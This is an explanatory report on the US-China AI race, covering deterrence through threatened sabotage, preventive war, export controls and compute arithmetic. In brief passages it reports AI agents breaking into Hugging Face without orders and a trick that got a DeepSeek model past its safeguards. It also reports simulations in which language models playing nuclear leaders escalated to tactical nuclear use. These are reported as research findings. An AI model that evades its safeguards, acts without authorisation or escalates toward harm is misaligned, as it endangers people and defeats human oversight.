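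Trump also claimed that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong, because China has had rules since August 2023 for companies that offer generative AI to the public, many of which must pass a security assessment first. These rules mostly cover what chatbots may say, so they may do little to prevent a loss of control, but they do impose costs on Chinese developers.

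In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help with the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the case for racing centres on a similar idea, that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. This idea makes some sense for weapons, since a stronger army can deter a weaker one. It makes much less sense for a loss of control, because being first would not protect Americans from an American system that its own developers couldn't stop.

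China may not be the deciding factor in American policy. The Straits Times describes Trump as reluctant to impede hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and he has called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax". Someone who believes that would oppose strict safety rules even if China had no AI industry. But other politicians who accept the danger also cite competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country needed "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he too worried about losing America's edge, according to Associated Press.

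### How much pressure would remain without China?

Without competition from China, most of the pressure on American companies would probably remain, because they also race each other for customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's explanation of its policy change mentions other developers without singling out Chinese ones, and City AM's headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, names an American rival. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

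The 2013 model allows a rough estimate of how much China adds to the risk of disaster. With the five main American developers as five teams, China as a sixth, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 83%, compared with 80% without China. But this assumes that American developers mind a Chinese victory no more than one by another American company. If many of them dread it far more, China's exit would reduce enmity as well as the number of teams. If enmity halved, the risk with five teams would be 60%. China's effect on the risk therefore depends more on how much it adds to American developers' fear of losing than on the number of Chinese competitors.

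A race can also continue after its original reason has gone. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience, and the project tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The comparison isn't perfect, since the United States was still at war with Japan, but people running large projects tend to find new reasons to continue them.

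Competition with China may matter mainly because it makes American AI companies harder to regulate. If Washington required the same precautions of every American developer, none would fall behind its American rivals by taking them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours this kind of regulation. The usual objection is that Chinese companies would not have to follow the rules, which would no longer apply if China left the race or accepted similar limits. An agreement with China would therefore reduce the danger much more if Washington then regulated its own companies than if it left them racing each other.

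## Could the race lead to war?

The race could lead to war, but a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI project looks unlikely. No state has ever attacked another for that reason, so researchers mostly have to reason about it without precedent. There is better evidence for the danger that AI makes armed forces decide faster and less reliably during a crisis that began over something else.

### Attacking before it is too late

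A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Some historians think Germany did this in 1914, when its leaders feared Russia's growing strength. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike.

The fear is that AI will give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, allowing it to impose its will on everyone else. A state would have good reason to attack only if it believed that its rival was about to gain such an advantage, that the advantage would last, and that force or sabotage could prevent it without unacceptable losses.

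*Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) argues that China and Russia would probably attack rather than let the United States dominate them permanently. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that war is unlikely. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, the country in the lead, currently the United States, is more likely to attack.

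Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington research organisation CNAS, recommends that US officials rehearse when and how the United States might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes has included strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider.

Governments seem to have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out. The United States thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq, unlike the United States and China today, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

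### Would the advantage be decisive?

A country might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by using AI to do AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a country could do a decade of AI development in a year. It might then invent weapons that its rivals couldn't match. A cyberweapon that destroyed a rival's power grid would leave its nuclear weapons intact, but sensors that could find every submarine might make the nuclear weapons on board vulnerable to attack.

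In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every warhead at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so a strike that destroyed 99% of them would still leave six. The defender could also isolate its command systems from outside networks, build decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

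Fearon's argument is strong against any claim that a modest lead in AI would let one country disarm another. It is less conclusive about a superintelligence, because nobody can list its abilities in advance. But a leader who ordered a disarming strike would risk losing whole cities if the forecast behind it were wrong, and Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecast of such an event was reliable.

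A state might still attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to become invincible. The evidence about China is mildly reassuring. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear of approaching defeat. That fits China's emphasis on using AI across the economy, though an American breakthrough could quickly change its leaders' minds.

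### Would it last?

Chinese labs have so far tended to catch up within months. If Beijing expects that to continue, it has little reason to start a war over a US lead that will soon disappear. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives this as one reason China might not attack, but adds that China might still fall behind, even with equally good models, because it has fewer chips to run them on.

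Automated research could also make a short lead much more valuable. China trails the United States by seven months on average. If American AI research became ten times faster, the United States would make almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace in those seven months. China could speed up too once it had similar systems, but it might fear what would happen before then.

The RAND study by Burdette and Demelash found that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first, according to the newsletter Import AI. This is a problem for anyone trying to warn governments about AGI, because convincing a leader that it is immensely powerful may make that leader more careful about building it, but also more willing to bomb a rival's data centre.

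### Could an attack stop the project?

Data centres are possible targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Stopping a superpower's AI development would be much harder. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

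Sabotage is easier, but it may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A country whose AI models were sabotaged would still have its researchers, and probably copies of its earlier models. A delay could matter a lot in a close race, but the attacker would have to weigh it against the risk of retaliation.

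### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep both countries from trying to dominate the other. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each country threatens to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. It could do so at several levels:

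| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI company's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model's training so that it performs badly |
| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling system |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening or attacking targets unrelated to AI |

The threat is supposed to work because a rival has reason to sabotage the project whether it succeeds or fails. The rival could end up dominated by the government whose developers control a superintelligence, or endangered along with everyone else if they lose control of it. A government that expects its rival to disable the project before it is finished has little to gain from spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, so both sides would hold back even without trusting each other.

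Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM is already the default situation, but they want governments to make it safer by telling rivals in advance what would trigger each response and by building large data centres far from cities. Alexandr Wang, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has since become Meta's chief AI officer and now helps to run the kind of project that MAIM is meant to restrain.

Delaney breaks the theory into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

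0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

for MAIM working roughly as its inventors describe. The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does this and the United States refuses to back down. That isn't a 17% chance of war, since the attacks might be purely digital and the United States might simply carry on. These are also one researcher's guesses. They are useful mainly because they show that someone can find MAIM fairly plausible and still think it more likely to fail than to work.

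### Why the threat might not work

Nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company can add chips and automate its research a little at a time. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable from outside. To help with this, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, without revealing any secrets. They call this speculative, and it would also require the rival to agree to the inspection.

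Delaney also replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that uncertainty probably makes it more cautious. This is a fair point about deliberate provocations. But vagueness also makes it easier to cross a line by accident, and a company under commercial pressure may not be thinking about Beijing's limits at all.

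A country could also hide its project, bury it or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that spies and hackers could still reach it. Delaney agrees that computing power is currently concentrated enough to sabotage. If that changed, MAIM could become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

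The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that it reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither side could gain from striking first, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead relies on each side's willingness to strike first. Each government would watch the other's labs with growing suspicion, and one wrong intelligence report could set off an attack.

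Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit this danger by relying on cyberattacks instead of missiles. They note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easy to disguise. But sabotage can't deter anyone if nobody notices it, and a company whose training run failed because of an ordinary bug might blame China. Similarly, if AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July got into a Chinese data centre without orders, Beijing might reasonably think Washington had sent them.

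Mazarr proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their own well enough that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over attempts to control the pace of AI. Mazarr's approach would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would remove one of the few threats that could stop a reckless project. The choice depends partly on whether a government fears war more than it fears a rival losing control of its AI. On present evidence, Mazarr's approach seems safer, because attacking a nuclear power is known to be dangerous and it is unclear whether a government could recognise a dangerous AI project in time.

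### When machines shorten the time to think

AI could help cause a war that neither government wants. Armed forces can use it to pick out targets, detect an attack and advise commanders, in seconds rather than the minutes or hours people used to take. If one side speeds up, the other has a reason to do the same, and both may have less time to notice a mistake.

Automated systems already make such mistakes in targeting. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time to check, so they relied on the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen.

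American and Soviet warning systems also falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the alarm as false. He was right, but he needed time to doubt the computer and permission to act on that doubt. A newer system that made fewer errors might still be more dangerous if officers came to trust it completely.

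Both countries want faster decisions. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An American security executive quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says the advantage is shifting to whichever side deploys good-enough models fastest. His employer sells security services, but the incentive he describes is real. It would remain even if frontier AI development halted, since armies could still deploy the models they already had.

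Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The value of such a rule depends on how much time and information those humans have. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

AI could also make a crisis safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between rivals. If a better warning system identified a false alarm in one minute instead of ten, leaders would have more time to think. That would help only if armed forces used the extra time to check the evidence rather than to strike sooner.

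### What happened in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when games had a deadline, as real crises often do.

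These results are better evidence against using these models as unsupervised advisers than they are about how likely war is. They don't show that AI would start a nuclear war in 95% of real crises, because the states were fictional, there were only 21 games, and no people played them for comparison. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win. No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons.

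An earlier experiment did include people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional US-China crisis and compared their choices with those of older language models. The models often agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. A commander could therefore find an AI adviser sensible most of the time and still get dangerous advice from it at a critical moment.

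### A crisis over something else

A war over Taiwan is easier to imagine than one that begins with an attack on a data centre. China claims the island, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the United States might fight to defend it. Delaney notes that once such a war began, attacks on US AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Commanders would also have strong reasons to trust their fastest systems.

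Cyberattacks could make such a crisis harder to interpret. CSIS's *Red Kraken* simulates a Chinese cyber campaign against the United States, in which a few days' disruption at ports could slow the movement of troops and supplies. American leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. An AI system could help by sorting through the reports quickly, but leaders would have few past cases for judging whether its answer was reliable.

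## What is the case for trying to win instead?

Supporters of winning the race believe that someone will probably build superintelligence soon, and that the world would be much safer if democracies did it first. They want the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead of China to be able to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. They are probably right that a big lead would be safer than a narrow one. They say much less about what the winner should do afterwards, or who would keep the winner in check.

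### The argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, set out the best-known version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian victor would be worse than a democratic one.
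4. Neither side can rely on an agreement to hold back.
5. Democracies should therefore stay well ahead and use part of their lead to make AI safe.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence did decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could make a war just as lopsided.

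He defends the third premise by arguing that past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. Perfectly obedient robots would remove that danger, so a dictatorship might never end. He says he prefers democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes, not because he knows which values are right.

On the fourth premise, he compares an agreement on superintelligence to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little, whereas it would have gained them a lot if both had agreed to have none. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be more like the second case, because a few months of secret work might decide the outcome.

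The conclusion treats a lead as time a country can use to fix safety problems. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix one and still lead by 18 months, while a country only two months ahead would fall behind.

Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Mateusz examined the argument in a forum essay for the research group Convergence Analysis and thinks these two texts did the most to spread it.

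By 2026 the argument had become common among companies and officials. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down without giving up the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that nothing else will matter if China gets ahead, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies for customers, so it would benefit from a policy that held those companies back.

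### How big a lead would be decisive?

A country can be far stronger than its opponent and still not get its way. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even the coalition that destroyed much of Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power. China is much stronger than any of these countries and has nuclear weapons.

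The United States might therefore win the race and gain only a stronger negotiating position, or the ability to win a war with terrible losses. Mateusz warns that both countries could then be worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War with more dangerous weapons.

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find submarines, sabotage missiles and shoot down any that remained. James Fearon's objections to a disarming strike suggest that a government relying on this would be taking an enormous gamble. But nobody can rule it out, and even a small chance of permanent domination by a rival is a good reason to worry. The second premise therefore describes a plausible danger that is worth preparing for, but it is too uncertain to base a plan for victory on.

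### What would the winner do next?

The writer Gwern Branwen presses this point in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and have every reason to rush. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share its technology or simply enjoy a year of fast economic growth. Gwern asks supporters of the race to say which they would choose and why a real government would go through with it.

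The United States has been in a similar position before, as the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but no president was willing to do so. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States did not manage to turn its four-year lead into a lasting settlement.

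Aschenbrenner's answer is that once China could see it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons. He says this is how the United States stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. But when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union and China already had the bomb. The treaty mostly restrained countries that had never built one, so it is a poor precedent for making a superpower accept defeat.

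This plan also ends with an agreement between rivals, which is in tension with the fourth premise. Aschenbrenner could say that a deal is easier to enforce when one side is clearly stronger. That is reasonable, but the dispute is then about when to negotiate, and a deal would still require some way to check that China was complying.

Anthropic avoids the problem differently, by saying that "race" is a misleading word because the contest for advantage continues with no finish line. This view is more realistic, but it makes giving up some of the lead for safety harder to justify. If the contest never ends, the country will always need its lead, and every month used for safety reduces that lead by a month.

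### Who would restrain the winner?

Aschenbrenner's worry about obedient robots applies to democracies too. An American president who wanted to ignore a court or cancel an election would currently need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, but with a robot army might need hardly anyone. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this one of three objections to racing in their report *The Manhattan Trap*. In Mateusz's summary, a small group controlling the decisive AI could erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

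The small group might also be a company. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has named one person or company having too much power as one of the two great risks of AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting Amodei decide how fast the industry should go, because his own company is winning the commercial race.

Some supporters of a lead accept part of this. Amodei's June 2026 essay treats the state both as a protector and as a possible source of AI-powered tyranny, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Supporters usually reply that the United States has elections, courts and a free press, while China's leaders face none of these. A coalition would also spread power among several countries, but only if the allies had powerful AI of their own, because countries that merely rented American models couldn't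 do much to restrain Washington.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful, citing a finding that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these results are about misuse by customers, and the best-known cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026 involved American models, partly because American agents are more capable.

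The third premise is still believable. Most people who value political freedom would prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. But they would prefer it partly because there are checks on American power, and a decisive advantage could remove those checks. The premise also gives no reason to prefer an American victory to an outcome in which nobody gains such an advantage.

### Would the lead go towards safety?

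Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called Amodei's proposal the "entente delusion" in 2024. He argued that if the West tries to win, China will too, and both will cut corners. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up no better off than the loser. Nobody can control what the winner has built, so both lose as soon as either one finishes.

Aschenbrenner also fears a close race, which is why he wants a large lead. He and Tegmark disagree mainly about whether a lead would give enough time to learn to control superintelligence, and whether anyone would use the time for that. Tegmark's argument is very strong if the research will take decades, but weaker if another year or two would greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei believes.

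American companies have so far used little of their lead over China for safety. The pauses of August 2026 lasted only weeks. One reason is that these companies also compete with each other. A company that uses six months of that lead for safety may stay ahead of DeepSeek but still lose to its American rivals.

Washington could fix this by making all American developers slow down together. It could also merge their work into one national project, which Aschenbrenner expects to happen in some form. Stopping would be easier with a single project, but putting the most powerful AI under one authority would worsen another problem with winning.

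Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and governments know it, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner hopes that a generous offer would prevent a last desperate attack, but he would make the offer only once American victory was clear, after the most dangerous period had passed.

### The view from Beijing

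If we swap the two countries' names in the second premise, an American lead becomes the threat. A Chinese official who read Aschenbrenner would learn that the United States plans to become unbeatable and then promise to leave China alone. China would have no way to enforce that promise. Even an official who believed the current American president would have to wonder whether the next one would keep it.

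*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. According to ABC Color, the Communist Party tabloid Global Times accused him of wanting to "strangle" China's AI development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also from Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

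Global Times is propaganda, so it is better evidence of what the Party wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders privately think. Yet it describes the order of events fairly accurately, since Amodei does want the United States to keep its lead while it seeks an agreement. He regards this as bargaining from strength, but Beijing can easily see it as being asked to negotiate after it has lost.

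Zvi takes a middle position in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supporting the export controls but opposing an aggressively hostile tone. A milder tone might help a little, though it wouldn't help much if China's main complaint is about the controls themselves.

### How the export controls work

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep its lead. A company that wants to send an advanced AI chip to China must get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The controls can also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which is why Taiwan's TSMC can't simply make the best ones for Huawei. Separate rules restrict exports of the machines that make chips.

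BIS measures chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

The policy has changed direction. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export powerful AI chips to China. It now reviews applications for some of these chips case by case, under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes an accompanying 25% tariff on covered chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere.

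The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. But Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell them to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Until November 2026 the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company couldn't freely buy the best chips, but it could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

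The rule that BIS released on 16 November tries to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

H100s. For comparison, DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips of the same generation.

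The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings. It can also apply to chips a data centre already has. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

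How strict the rule is will depend largely on BIS, which will judge applications from data centres case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese lab might also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be a clumsy way to train a large model, but it could work well for serving customers.

### Do the controls buy time or feed the race?

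The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison overstates the gap between the countries, since Chinese companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled. But Chinese AI executives complain about the shortage. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor America can control.

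Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024. He thought that electricity would matter more than chips, and that China could probably make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years. China hasn't managed this yet, which suggests that the controls on chipmaking tools have worked better than he expected.

Nvidia opposes strict controls. In January 2025 it said a proposed worldwide system of limits risked "squandering" America's advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The company wants to sell more chips, but its argument has some force. If Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on developing better chips.

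But Beijing already wanted its own chips before the controls, as its 2014 chip fund shows. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Even so, the controls must have made self-sufficiency more urgent.

They have also given Beijing a reason to retaliate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes China's ability to restrict rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. Xi chose to be friendly when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. If he retaliates later, the two governments could find it harder to work together on AI safety.

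Whether the controls are worth these drawbacks depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it comes within two or three years, China has little time to replace American chips, and the controls could add months to the American lead when they matter most. If it takes 15 years, China may by then have a complete chip industry of its own and no longer need American chips.

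## Would China take the lead if the United States slowed down alone?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He also thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger, but China trails by only about seven months on average. By his reasoning, the United States couldn't get that much time by slowing down alone.

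His constraint implies that every month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, which is probably too pessimistic. Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and have far less compute, so a modest American slowdown would slow them too and probably leave the United States ahead. The United States could still lose the lead if it slowed down for a long time, or if it banned automated AI research and China didn't.

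Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He doesn't want to stop training new models. He wants evaluators inside every frontier company, limits that companies in democracies agree on among themselves, and eventually coordination with governments such as China's. If the democracies adopted limits and China didn't, the United States would in effect be slowing down alone.

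### How Chinese labs keep up

Fast-following means advancing more cheaply by copying, buying or learning from the leader's work. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk compares it to cycling close behind another rider, which takes much less energy than riding in front.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is the best-known method. American developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. This uses a lot of compute, and a Chinese lab can save much of it by distilling the finished model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. This shows how well distillation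 works rather than how much Chinese labs copy American models. But Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, the others can distil it from that developer's model.

Chinese labs can also wait for prices to fall. American labs pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to more buyers at lower prices a few months later. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Labs can also learn from rivals by hiring their researchers, reading their publications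 or stealing their secrets.

### What would a cut in compute cost?

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 of those months.

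Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth

13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months.

Distillation recovers two doublings' worth, so it helps China as much as having four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison. The remaining US lead of 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured.

Now suppose the US government halved the compute that American labs could use for frontier AI. The ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead without distillation would fall by 3.25 months. The effect on the actual lead depends on how distillation works. It might always be worth 6.5 months, or it might always close half the gap:

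| American compute | Ratio to China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

For deep cuts, the last column is probably more accurate, because a lab can't learn much from a model that is no better than its own. In both cases the United States could halve its compute and stay ahead. The lead also wouldn't shrink immediately, since American labs would keep the models they had already built.

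### Where the estimate could be wrong

The compute ratio is uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one overall and 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart. At 3.25 months per doubling, a ratio of nine gives a lead of about ten months and a ratio of 3.5 gives about six. Six months is shorter than the measured lag even before subtracting anything for distillation, so these numbers can't all be right.

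A doubling might also be worth more than 3.25 months. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, halving American compute could use up the entire lead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of progress in AI software could change by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions, so the 3.25-month figure is only a rough estimate.

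The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays the same after the cut. If the United States froze its compute while China's doubled every year, China would gain about 3.25 more months each year. A permanent freeze is therefore much riskier than a single cut. Washington could avoid this problem by tying the limit to China's compute. Parrack mentions research spending at twice China's level as one possibility.

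Chinese labs might also find ways to do more with fewer chips. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only so much and that Chinese labs have made innovations of their own. ChinaTalk agrees that they have innovated, but argues that American labs can run more experiments and that Chinese efficiency gains spread to the United States too. This argument is convincing as long as Chinese labs keep publishing their methods. If they stopped, American labs would learn less from them, and a large Chinese breakthrough could be hard to see from outside.

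### Limits on research

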